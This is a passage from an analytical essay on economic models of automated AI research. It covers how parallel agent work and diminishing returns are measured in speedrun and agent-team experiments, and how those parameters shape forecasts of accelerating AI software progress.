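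Some improvements do seem to depend on earlier ones. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, 18 AI models worked on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Claude Opus 5 set one of its records by retuning a setting that hadn't helped until other parts of the recipe changed. Claude Fable 5 found pairs of changes that made the results worse individually but better together. These examples don't show how common such dependence is. Even a complete test would measure only how much work researchers could have done in parallel, and teams can still duplicate one another when the work is easy to divide.

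### How many runs would it take?

The Prime Intellect experiments also show how noisy the results would be. After a day, two runs of the same model with the same software typically differed by about 54 training steps. The best runs of Kimi K3, one of the stronger models, had gained about 160 steps by then.

Suppose a single agent gains 150 steps on average, and teams' results vary by the same percentage as a single agent's. Ten runs with one agent and ten with a team of four would then give λ with a standard error of about 0.1. If each agent had eight GPUs, this would take 9,600 GPU-hours. A company could afford that. In May 2026, two coding agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours in two weeks, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Ten runs for every cell of the three-by-three grid would take about 121,000 GPU-hours, and a precise β would probably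 take more, because small gains from mature versions are harder to distinguish from noise.

Noise can also bias λ upwards. A larger team tests more candidates, so it is more likely to find one that looks good by luck. When METR repeatedly re-tested the improvements that agents reported on the speedrun, those from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared entirely. An experimenter needs to re-test each team's final result before comparing teams.

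### What the speedrun studies measure

METR's April 2026 historical study of the 77 records can't identify either parameter, because nobody controlled how many people or agents were working and the failed attempts are missing. It does explain why early progress was so fast. Methods that contributors imported from elsewhere account for a 6.7-fold speedup, compared with 1.6-fold for ideas invented in the contest.

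In July 2026, METR estimated the human effort behind the records from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's analysis of the code. Each 1% improvement cost about $200 of labour early on and about $2,500 later. Much of this increase reflects research that other people had done before the contest began, so someone who ignored the imports might wrongly attribute all of it to fishing out.

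Within the later period, the labour needed for each 1% improvement hardly changed while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR notes that this implies a β of about 0, but doubts that it would hold over a wider range. In the law of motion, the labour needed for each 1% is proportional to I^(1−λ) × A^β, so β is 0 if the number of people working at once also stayed the same. If that number rose and λ is below 1, β would have to be negative. The estimate is also sensitive to errors in the labour figures. If the labour needed for each 1% had really risen by half while A doubled, β would be about 0.6.

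METR then ran agents from record 78, spending up to $10,000 on each run over as long as five days, to measure each agent's expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which people would make as much progress as the agent. The agent would make more progress than people on a smaller budget, and less on a larger one. The highest estimate was $3,300, for Claude Opus 4.8, which cut training time by about 1.5%.

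In these runs, extra money bought more work in sequence, not more agents, so the results contain no information about λ. Progress could slow because good ideas are running out or because the agent is stuck, so the results don't isolate β either.

An earlier METR evaluation, RE-Bench, varied both the time limit and the number of independent attempts. With two hours per task, the agents did better than human experts, but the humans gained more from extra time. METR kept the best score from several attempts, so the comparison gives some evidence about λ for agents that never share their work. RE-Bench doesn't compare the same task at different stages of maturity, which measuring β requires.

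METR also tried starting agents from a much older speedrun record, number 12, but the models had memorized improvements that people had made since. The agents' progress from early versions would therefore look too fast. Agents have already contributed to more recent records and may have taken the improvements that other agents find easiest, so progress from late versions could look too slow. Both errors make β appear higher than it is.

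### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why it matters who did the earlier work. They compare research to picking apples from a tree. People can reach every apple, but agents can reach only the low ones:

apples remaining = h·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find apples. Agents are cheap and fast, so they progress faster at first, but they eventually run out of apples they can reach.

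The model is theoretical and doesn't measure either parameter, but it shows how an experiment could go wrong. Only the total amount of agent work matters in the equation, so ten agents working for a day pick as many apples as one agent working for ten days, which is equivalent to a λ of 1. But if one agent has enough time to pick nearly all the low apples, ten agents will pick almost the same total in the same time, and an experimenter who compared only the totals would wrongly attribute the small gain to duplication. If she instead compared how long they took to pick a target number of apples, she would find that ten agents are ten times as fast.

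The model also shows that a single number can't always describe how mature a technology is. Two trees might each start with 50 low apples and 50 high ones. People who pick 40 from the first tree might leave 30 low and 30 high, while agents, who can reach only the low apples, would leave 10 low and 50 high on the second. Each tree then has 60 apples, but the next agent can reach three times as many on the first. An experimenter who treated the trees as equally mature would get different values of β depending on which one she used.

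### Results from teams of agents

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing experiment to the first row of the grid in *AIRA2*. They ran 1, 2, 4 and 8 agents, each with its own GPU, for 72 hours on 30 machine-learning competitions. The table shows how the results ranked against human entries, with 100 being the best.

| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
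|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Four agents did slightly better in 3 hours than one agent did in 24. An eightfold speedup from four times as many agents implies a λ of about 1.5. Eight agents did about as well as four, and the standard errors of about 3.5 points are larger than any of these differences.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that a lone agent tends to get stuck improving one mediocre approach, while a team explores several. Sharing was essential, since eight agents that worked independently reached only 65.2 after 72 hours, barely better than a single agent.

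This experiment varied how much work agents did in parallel and in sequence, but every run started from scratch. To estimate β, the experimenters would also have needed to ask fresh teams to improve existing solutions of different quality.

The best evidence for larger teams comes from software engineering. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave between 1 and 1,024 agents six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch. On the document converter pandoc, 8 agents were passing more than 30% of the tests at the 90-minute check, 32 agents at the 60-minute check and 128 agents at the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents therefore took about a third of the time, which implies a λ of about 0.4. A single agent took between two and six hours. Comparing that with the 128 agents' time gives a λ between 0.29 and 0.51.

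These values are rough because the times come from occasional checks. The task also differs from research, since the agents were copying a program whose behaviour they could observe. Copying takes much less guesswork about which ideas will work, and may be easier to divide among workers.

λ also depends on how the agents cooperate. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), teams tried to speed up GPU programs. Those that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced programs that took 1.9% to 27.5% less time to run than those by agents working independently. *ENPIRE* (2026) extends parallel research to physical equipment. Each agent had its own robot and could copy successful methods from the others, and larger groups found a reliable way to control the robots much sooner. A λ measured in such experiments belongs to a particular way of organising agents, and better coordination software could raise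 it.

### When agents slow down for other reasons

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, show why measuring β from the slowdown in one agent's progress as the technology improves can fail. They let agents work on a programming-contest problem until progress had nearly stopped. Then they either let the same agents continue or gave the best solution to fresh agents with no memory of earlier attempts. Each agent made 30 more proposals.

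| | Gain with the same agents | Gain with fresh agents |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Four agents sharing solutions | 1.4% | 9.2% |

The fresh agents faced the same problem with the same remaining ideas, so fishing out can't explain the difference. Agents with a long history made smaller changes and reasoned less before each one. Each figure averages only three runs, and the fresh agents' results varied widely, but the fresh agents did better on average in all three set-ups. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents working on AI research tasks also typically stopped improving after about nine hours, which is consistent with losing track of a growing history.

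This kind of stalling can also distort estimates of λ. Tan and colleagues gave one agent the same total budget as four separate agents. If λ were 1 or less and the law of motion held, splitting the budget among four agents could not beat giving it all to one. Yet the four agents did better on three of the four tasks, because each had a shorter history. An experimenter could mistake this for a λ above 1. Using fresh agents and short runs reduces both errors.

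### Experiments or historical data?

In their November 2025 article estimating r, Whitfill and Ho argue that further analysis of historical data will add little and that experiments are a better approach. One of their reasons is that nobody can measure past research input well. Counting papers about language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came to language models from computer vision. Counting only staff and computing power at a leading company leaves out academic research.

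They also object that output data often contain only an average growth rate. They add that automation could increase research input by several orders of magnitude within a few years, far outside the conditions for which economists developed the law of motion.

Whitfill and Ho suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and testing whether methods that work on small models also work on large ones. Random budgets would also help with the problem Chan and colleagues raise, that hardware and software have improved together. Whitfill and Ho acknowledge that experiments could still rely on a wrong model, and that few organisations can afford them at the largest scale.

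The case for these experiments is strongest for λ, because an experimenter can change the number of agents a hundredfold in an afternoon, while the number of human researchers has rarely even doubled suddenly. The case is weaker for β, because years of real progress cover a much wider range of A than a few days of agent work. Starting agents from an earlier state of the field is useful only if the models haven't memorized the later advances.

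### Would the results apply to real research?

Copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas. In the Prime Intellect experiments, even different models found similar improvements, and none invented a fundamentally new method. If four copies work separately and the experimenter keeps only the best result, the only benefit is a better chance of a lucky run. With an average gain of 150 steps and the variation that Prime Intellect measured, the best of four runs would gain about 200 steps, which corresponds to a λ of only 0.2. Trammell expects developers will eventually be able to make groups of agents more diverse than human teams, so this limitation may not last.

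A small contest may also run out of improvements sooner than frontier research. After Tan and colleagues restarted their team on the programming problem, its score rose by 11.2% in the next round, then by 4.8% and 1.7% after further restarts. If the rounds were equally long, the implied β would rise from about 11 to about 35, which suggests the score was approaching a ceiling, but the law of motion assumes a constant β and no ceiling. NanoGPT has had more room to improve, but METR warns that training a small model may not resemble research on models hundreds of times larger.

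More capable agents could also change the results. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents can reach higher apples, so a technology that seems exhausted with one generation may still offer many opportunities for the next. Chan and colleagues add that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Experimenters would therefore have to repeat their measurements as agents improve.

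Finally, λ may differ between agents and people. Trammell thinks agents could be much easier to coordinate because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share results without years of training. But they also share blind spots, so their λ could be higher or lower than that of human researchers.

This matters when combining experimental estimates with historical ones. Suppose human researchers have a λ of 0.6 and a historical r of 1.2, so β is 0.5. If agents have a λ of 0.4 and face the same β, their r is 0.8. But someone who combined the agents' λ with the historical r would get a β of 0.33 and still expect automated research to have an r of 1.2.

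## Which forecasts of automated research depend on both parameters?

The ratio r determines whether fully automated research on AI software would speed up or slow down. The pace of that change also depends on λ, so forecasters who agree on r can still disagree by years about timing.

### When software supplies the researchers

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips, and A is the efficiency of its AI software. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so research input is proportional to A. Writing it as kA, where k is a constant, turns the law of motion into

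g = θ k^λ A^(λ − β)

A 1% improvement in the software now raises growth by about λ%, because it adds researchers, and lowers growth by about β%, because it uses up easy discoveries. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β (r above 1), stays constant if they are equal (r = 1), and slows down if λ is smaller (r below 1). Halving both parameters doesn't change which of these happens.

Halving them does change the timing. In the earlier equation for growth off the trend, d(ln g)/dt = λ·g_I − β·g, research input now grows as fast as technology, so g_I equals g. If g₀ is the growth rate just after automation, the solution is

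g(t) = g₀ / (1 − (λ − β)·g₀·t)

When r is above 1, the denominator eventually reaches zero and growth becomes infinite. This happens at time

T = 1/((λ − β)·g₀) = 1/(g₀·λ·(1 − 1/r))

Nobody expects growth to become infinite. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The time to blow-up, T, is still a useful measure of speed, because the pace of progress has doubled by halfway to T and risen tenfold by 90% of T.

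When r is below 1, the same solution describes a boost to growth that fades. The growth rate halves after 1/(g₀·λ·(1/r − 1)), and the next halving takes twice as long. The table shows both cases for software that grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year just after automation, a doubling time of about eight months.

| λ | Time to blow-up if r is 1.25 | Time for the pace to halve if r is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
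| 1 | 5 years | 4 years |
| 0.5 | 10 years | 8 years |
| 0.25 | 20 years | 16 years |

For a given initial pace, stronger duplication therefore delays an acceleration but also makes a temporary boost last longer.

Chan and colleagues' forecast depends heavily on λ, even with r held fixed. With their λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01, each doubling of software multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent doublings have, and find that progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. With the λ of 0.4 used in *GATE* and the same r, their method gives about four and a half years to reach that speed.

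Uncertainty about r also affects the timing. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) fitted a probability distribution to one of Whitfill and Ho's intervals for r, from 0.73 to 2.09. The chance that r is above 1 was 74%. In those cases, the median time to blow-up was about 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The long waits come from values of r barely above 1, where growth hardly accelerates.

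Li and colleagues set β to 1.01 throughout. Since λ − β equals β·(r − 1), a β of 0.3 would make every wait about 3.4 times as long. The median wait would be nearly five years, and the 74% figure wouldn't change.

All these formulas require a measure of A that doubles when the supply of research labour doubles. Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates of r use training efficiency instead, and that nobody knows how to convert gains in training efficiency into a number of researchers. If one doubling of training efficiency were equivalent to two doublings of labour, the relevant r would be twice the published estimate.

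### A fixed supply of compute

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A common way to include it is to split research input into labour, L, and compute for experiments, C:

I = L^α C^(1−α)

Here α is labour's share in the research input, I. If compute is fixed, 1% more labour raises I by α% and the pace of progress by λα%, so the labour exponent is p = λα.

Dividing p = λα by β gives **r_cog** = λα/β, the number of times software eventually doubles when research labour doubles and compute stays the same. The formulas for automated research still work if p replaces λ and r_cog replaces r, so progress accelerates only if r_cog is above 1. For example, if λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and α is 0.5, then r is 1.5 but r_cog is 0.75, so progress would slow down.

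Past growth doesn't reveal α if labour and compute both grew along steady trends. Writing g_L and g_C for their growth rates, the two effects on growth cancel when

λ·(α·g_L + (1 − α)·g_C) = β·g_A

Rearranging this gives

r_cog = α·g_A / (α·g_L + (1 − α)·g_C)

λ and β have dropped out, but α hasn't. Suppose that research labour grew by 40% a year, compute by 80% and software efficiency by 60%. Every row of this table fits those trends perfectly:

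| Assumed α | Growth of research input | r | r_cog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 48% | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 70% | 0.86 | 0.21 |

If the model includes compute, we can't tell from steady trends whether automated research would accelerate. An analyst who ignored compute would be using the first row, which gives the most optimistic answer.

Company budgets could help estimate α. If the formula for research input is right and a company minimises its costs, labour's share of its research spending equals α. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report such figures, including how they divide research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers.

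### When labour is a poor substitute for compute

The formula with α assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the condition for accelerating progress at other elasticities:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for sustained acceleration | What a forecaster needs to know |
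|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β | whether r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | λα > β | whether r_cog is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β < 0 | only the sign of β |

With an elasticity below 1, fixed compute limits research input, as scarce laboratory equipment does. If the elasticity is 0.5 and labour and compute each account for half of research costs, unlimited labour can at most double the input. The pace of progress then rises by a factor of at most 2 if λ is 1, or 1.41 if λ is 0.5. After that, research input barely grows, and progress slows as the easy discoveries run out.

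Acceleration could continue only if research got easier as technology advanced, meaning a negative β. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers would also make faster and faster progress. Historical trends are more informative here than in the other two cases, because steady growth with rising research input implies a positive β for any λ above zero. A forecaster can therefore rule out sustained acceleration without knowing the value of either parameter.

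The elasticity is very uncertain. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more compute the companies used per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages, and found an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest models. Each experiment becomes more expensive as the models grow. More efficient software doesn't help, because it reduces the cost of experiments and of the biggest models in the same proportion. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

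Neither result is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

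### Forethought's model

Forethought used p and r_cog to forecast how much progress automated AI research would produce. The forecast starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. It assumes that compute stays fixed and that the elasticity of substitution is 1.

From then on, a simple rule gives the length of each doubling of software:

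next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p·(1/r_cog − 1))

Forethought also assumes that software has a ceiling. Each doubling lowers r_cog by the same amount, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. Forethought ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r_cog at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
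| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The results are in years of overall AI progress at its recent pace. Forethought attributes half of that progress to software and half to compute, so three years of overall progress is equivalent to six years of software progress.

| Amount of progress | Chance that it happens within a year | Chance that it happens within four months |
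|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Two variants, one that allows time to retrain models and one in which automation arrives gradually, led to similar conclusions.

Forethought reached its median r_cog of 1.2 by making several rough adjustments to Epoch AI's estimate of about 1.4 for computer vision. It doubled that estimate because more efficient training also produces more capable systems, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after a model's initial training. It reduced the figure to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new, larger hardware on which to find easy improvements. Finally, it subtracted 0.5 because it expects returns to worsen before 2030. Removing either of the two upward adjustments would put the median below 1.

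The two reductions for compute more than halve the estimate. If α is 0.5, the formula for r_cog gives the same reduction when compute has grown about 1.4 times as fast as labour. If compute has grown faster than that, 1.2 is too high.

### Where the values of p come from

Forethought's median p of 0.3 is the product of a λ of 0.6 and an α of 0.5. Forethought says in a footnote that it isn't aware of good evidence about λ, so the value of 0.6 is a judgement. The footnote refers readers to a discussion of the "R&D parallelization penalty" in the online tool for an earlier forecasting model, which Davidson, one of the paper's two authors, published in 2023. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that Forethought hadn't justified its estimate of diminishing returns to parallel labour.

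The range for p is fairly wide. With an α of 0.5, it covers values of λ from 0.3 to 1.2. The Stockfish estimate of λ, about 0.4, would give a p of 0.2, inside the range, while Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 would give 0.7, slightly above it.

Forethought describes p as less important than the other three inputs. This is true in its model, partly because of the ceiling. Suppose r_cog starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is at its median distance, which Forethought converts to 44 doublings. After about seven doublings, r_cog falls to 1 and the acceleration ends. By then, the pace has risen by only 8% if p is 0.15, 16% if p is 0.3 and 36% if p is 0.6.

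p matters much more when returns are high. If r_cog starts at 2.4, progress peaks at about 3, 8 or 60 times its initial pace for the same three values.

When r_cog is below 1, a low p can produce more progress than a high one. For example, with an r_cog of 0.8, an initial speed-up of 16 and no ceiling, software would double about 38 times in the first year after automation if p is 0.15, 28 times if p is 0.3 and 20 times if p is 0.6. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so three years of overall progress corresponds to 24 doublings of software. The forecast of three years' progress in one would therefore come true in the first two cases, even though progress would slow down throughout the year. With the median ceiling, it would come true only if p is 0.15.

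### How p can act twice

The other reason p seems unimportant in Forethought's model is that the initial speed-up is a separate input. In the law of motion, p also determines the initial speed-up. If all the new labour worked in parallel and p stayed constant over such a large increase, 900 times as much labour would multiply the pace by 900^p.

The table compares the two approaches, assuming an r_cog of 1.2 and no ceiling. Software doubles every three months before automation, a continuous growth rate of 277% a year. With a speed-up of 8 and a p of 0.3, for example, the time to blow-up is 1/(8 × 2.77 × 0.3 × (1 − 1/1.2)), or 0.9 years.

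| p | Time to blow-up with a fixed speed-up of 8 | Speed-up of 900^p | Time to blow-up with that speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.8 years | 2.8 | about 5 years |
| 0.3 | 0.9 years | 7.7 | about 11 months |
| 0.6 | 0.45 years | 59 | about 3 weeks |

Quadrupling p cuts the time until the blow-up by a factor of four if the speed-up is fixed, and by a factor of about 85 if p also sets the speed-up. A higher p makes progress faster on the first day and increases how much it accelerates with each further doubling of software.

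Some of the new labour can come from faster thinking rather than extra copies working in parallel, however. Forethought treats the two differently because a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast doesn't duplicate anyone's work. In a rough calculation with its median values, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up by a further factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a combined speed-up of 15.

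If α stays at 0.5 and λ varies, this method gives speed-ups of about 9, 15 and 42 for the three values of p, and times to blow-up of about 19 months, 6 months and 1 month. The value of p still enters the calculation twice, but the range is much narrower than with 900^p. A forecaster who uses this method needs separate values for λ and α, because their product no longer determines the result.

The 900-fold increase is also an assumption. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI takes about as much compute to run as today's systems. That would be 1,000 to 100,000 times the labour of a company with 2,000 human researchers. If all of this labour worked in parallel, progress would be about 8 to 32 times as fast with a p of 0.3, and about 60 to 1,000 times as fast with a p of 0.6. Forecasts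 of the initial jump therefore become more sensitive to p as the expected workforce grows.

Chan and colleagues' own 17-month forecast leaves out the jump in labour, since it starts from the recent pace of progress. The jump would be hard to include with their parameters. They ignore compute, so p equals their λ of 1.40, and a 900-fold increase in labour would immediately make progress nearly 14,000 times as fast. A λ above 1 may describe gradual growth in a small field, but it isn't believable for a jump this large.

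### Sampling p and r_cog independently

In each run of its model, Forethought draws p and r_cog independently, although both contain λ and α. It justifies using p and r_cog instead of λ, α and β by arguing that the available evidence bears directly on p and r_cog.

This is a good argument as far as λ is concerned. We can estimate r from a steady trend, but not λ or β separately, so a forecaster who drew λ and β independently would ignore the main thing the data show. Many of her draws would combine a high λ with a low β and give an r that contradicts the historical record.

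The argument is weaker for α. In the earlier example with steady growth in labour and compute, raising α from 0.5 to 0.8 increases p by 60% and doubles r_cog. Both should be higher when labour is more important relative to compute, so draws with a high p should tend to have a high r_cog too. Drawing p and r_cog independently produces too few cases where both are high, which are the cases where progress accelerates fastest.

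Drawing the initial speed-up independently of p is a bigger problem. One draw might combine a speed-up of 32 with a p of 0.15, but at that p, 900 times as much parallel labour would raise the pace only 2.8-fold. Faster thinking could explain part of the gap, but it would also raise the speed-up in draws with a higher p. Linking the two inputs would produce more very fast forecasts and more very slow ones, so Forethought's results probably understate the uncertainty.

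There is still some reason to keep the speed-up separate. Forethought based its range partly on surveys. In one, five AI researchers estimated how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress. Their answers imply that software progress would be about 10 times as fast, or 28 times when they considered each source of improvement separately. These guesses don't rely on the law of motion holding for a 900-fold increase. But a researcher who expects a large speed-up probably also believes that extra labour is productive, which is what a high p means.

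### Forecasts from growth rates alone

A forecaster who asks only whether progress would accelerate can avoid both λ and β. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) does this with a model in which AI gradually takes over research tasks. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if two quantities fall quickly enough: the compute needed to run AI, so that the same chips supply more labour, and the share of tasks that only humans can do.

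Each condition has its own version of r, which is a ratio of growth rates when trends are steady. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown at a continuous rate of 92% a year and research labour at 86%, so r for efficiency is 1.07. For the shrinking share of human tasks, measured by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, r is 3.45. Both must be above 1, and they were in 49% of random draws. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate that probability.

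Nearly half of the uncertainty about the outcome comes from the growth rate of efficiency. Better estimates of λ wouldn't reduce it, because λ affects the result only through the two returns, which Tadepalli measures directly. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which is the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied.

Estimating how long an acceleration would take requires β as well as these growth rates. In Tadepalli's model, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises the growth rate by β·(r − 1)%, where r is the lower of the two returns.

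A value of r below 1 for software doesn't rule out acceleration, because other industries can contribute. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a blow-up within six years. The strength of the feedback loops relative to diminishing returns determines whether growth accelerates, but the six-year figure also depends on the simulation's starting pace.

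### Delays

Even a short delay between finding an improvement and using it changes which parameters matter. Li and colleagues consider a model in which better software adds to the research workforce only after a fixed delay D, but each discovery immediately makes the next one harder to find. Growth never becomes infinite in this model, whatever the value of r. If r is above 1, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by r in each period of length D. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.39, the number of times A has doubled would itself double about every six months.

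λ and β don't affect this long-run pattern except through their ratio. They matter most early on, while software still takes much longer than D to double and the delay makes little difference.

Other recent models also treat the length of the feedback loop as a limit on speed. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the ratio between the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of research determines whether improvements build on one another. The time needed to develop each new system limits how fast they build. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that accelerating growth would probably end when developers could no longer shorten the development cycle.

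### Diverting AI labour to other work

A company or government might try to slow an acceleration by assigning some automated researchers to other work, such as safety. Li and colleagues show that if r is above 1, diverting a constant share s of them doesn't prevent a blow-up but multiplies the time to reach it by (1 − s)^(−λ). For a given s, the proportional delay therefore depends only on λ.

Suppose r is 1.39 and software initially doubles every 4.5 months. If half the researchers move to other work, the time to blow-up rises from 17 months to 44 with a λ of 1.40, and from 58 months to 77 with a λ of 0.4. A lower λ means researchers duplicate more of one another's work, so losing half of them makes less difference.

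Diverting a growing share of the researchers as the software improves can prevent the blow-up, and the share required at each level of software quality depends only on r. If r is 1.39, diverting 47% of the researchers would be enough once software is ten times as good as at the start, and 85% once it is a thousand times as good. Growth would then continue at a constant rate.

The value of r alone doesn't determine whether safety work could keep up with capabilities research. Li and colleagues suppose that a constant share of AI labour goes to research on overseeing AI systems, and that this research has its own λ and β. As the blow-up approaches, oversight falls further and further behind capabilities if λ − β is lower for oversight research than for capabilities research, and pulls ahead if it is higher. The size of the share affects this outcome only if λ − β is exactly equal in the two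 fields.

For example, if r is 1.39 in both fields but λ is 1.40 for capabilities and 0.4 for oversight, the differences are 0.39 and 0.11, and oversight falls behind. If the two values of λ were swapped, oversight would pull ahead, although r would still be 1.39 in both fields.

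## Does the duplication parameter stay constant as researchers multiply?

The law of motion treats λ as a fixed number. If λ is 0.5, each doubling of research input raises the pace of progress by 41%, whether the number of researchers grows from one to two or from one billion to two billion. The available estimates of λ come from mostly gradual increases, much smaller than the thousandfold jump that automation might bring. An estimate that is accurate for those increases could be wrong for such a jump.

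### Extrapolating beyond the data

Trammell gives the example of doubling productivity at a robot factory. Suppose 100 engineers could do this in a year. For the same starting point and target, N^λ·T is constant, where N is the number of engineers and T is the time they take. Doubling productivity in ten minutes means working about 53,000 times as fast. That would take about 5 million engineers if λ is 1 and about 280 billion if λ is 0.5.

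Neither answer is believable. The engineers would still have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds, and nobody can do that in ten minutes. But the law of motion has no minimum time, so with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress in any period.

The historical record covers a much narrower range than a 900-fold increase, which is almost ten doublings. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of American researchers grew 100-fold over seven decades, and Bloom and colleagues' wage-adjusted measure grew only 23-fold over a similar period. The most precise estimate of λ comes from the Stockfish record, which covers about a decade in which testing grew by 23% a year, or roughly three doublings.

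Chan and colleagues warn that economists have checked these models only against growth of a few per cent a year, and that the models may fail for very large amounts of research labour. The warning applies to their own 17-month forecast, which keeps λ at 1.40 while software doubles nine times and the automated workforce therefore grows 512-fold.

Gradual growth can also make λ look higher than it would be in a sudden expansion. As research grew over the twentieth century, scientists founded specialised journals, split into subfields and built shared databases, which helped more people work without repeating one another. A λ estimated from that period includes the benefit of these changes. If the number of researchers grew 900-fold overnight, they would have to start with the tools and institutions that already existed.

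### Trammell's model

In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026), Trammell adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once. He uses the term "parallelization technology" for the means of dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents, which lets a single project use more computing power. Another would be a simulator accurate enough for the robot factory to test many changes to its production line at the same time.

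Effective research input is then whichever is scarcer, the raw input or the amount that current parallelization technology can handle. Trammell's summary of the paper gives this rule in words. A simple reconstruction in the notation of the law of motion is

g = θ A^(−β) × min(I, M)^λ

where M is the largest research input that researchers can put to use at once. While I is below M, this is the ordinary law of motion. Once I is above M, extra researchers add nothing, and the effective λ drops to zero until someone raises M.

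After full automation, with a fixed number of chips, I grows in proportion to A. Suppose that M rises by q% whenever technology improves by 1%. If M is the scarcer of the two, growth is proportional to A^(λq − β), so it stays constant when q equals β/λ, or 1/r. Trammell's three cases then correspond to three ranges of q, assuming that r is above 1:

- **q is 1 or more.** Parallelization technology keeps up with the research workforce, and the standard result holds.
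- **q is between 1/r and 1.** Parallelization technology falls behind the workforce but still improves fast enough to outweigh fishing out. Progress accelerates, but more slowly than in the standard model.
- **q is exactly 1/r.** Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

In this reconstruction, growth fades if q is below 1/r. The table shows the outcomes when λ is 0.5, β is 0.4, software initially grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year, and M is the limiting factor from the start.

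| q | r | λq − β | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.10 | blow-up after 10 years |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.05 | blow-up after 20 years |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0 | constant growth |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | −0.10 | growth halves in 10 years |

A forecaster who knew λ and β exactly would not know which row applied. An r below 1 still rules out an explosion, because the limit can only reduce the effect of extra researchers. But an r above 1 is no longer enough for an explosion, because q·r must also be above 1 once the limit binds.

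The workforce might not reach the limit for some time. If q is 0.6 and M is ten times as large as research input just after automation, it reaches the limit only when software has become about 300 times as efficient. Progress would accelerate until then and slow afterwards.

Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. He argues that the usual evidence for one is incomplete, particularly as a guide to its timing, and that hardly anyone has studied how quickly parallelization technology improves. Automated researchers could also work on improving that technology, but they would face the same limits there.

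Chan and colleagues cite Trammell when they warn about very large amounts of research labour. They treat this as one uncertainty among several and still use the standard law in their calculation.

### When λ falls gradually

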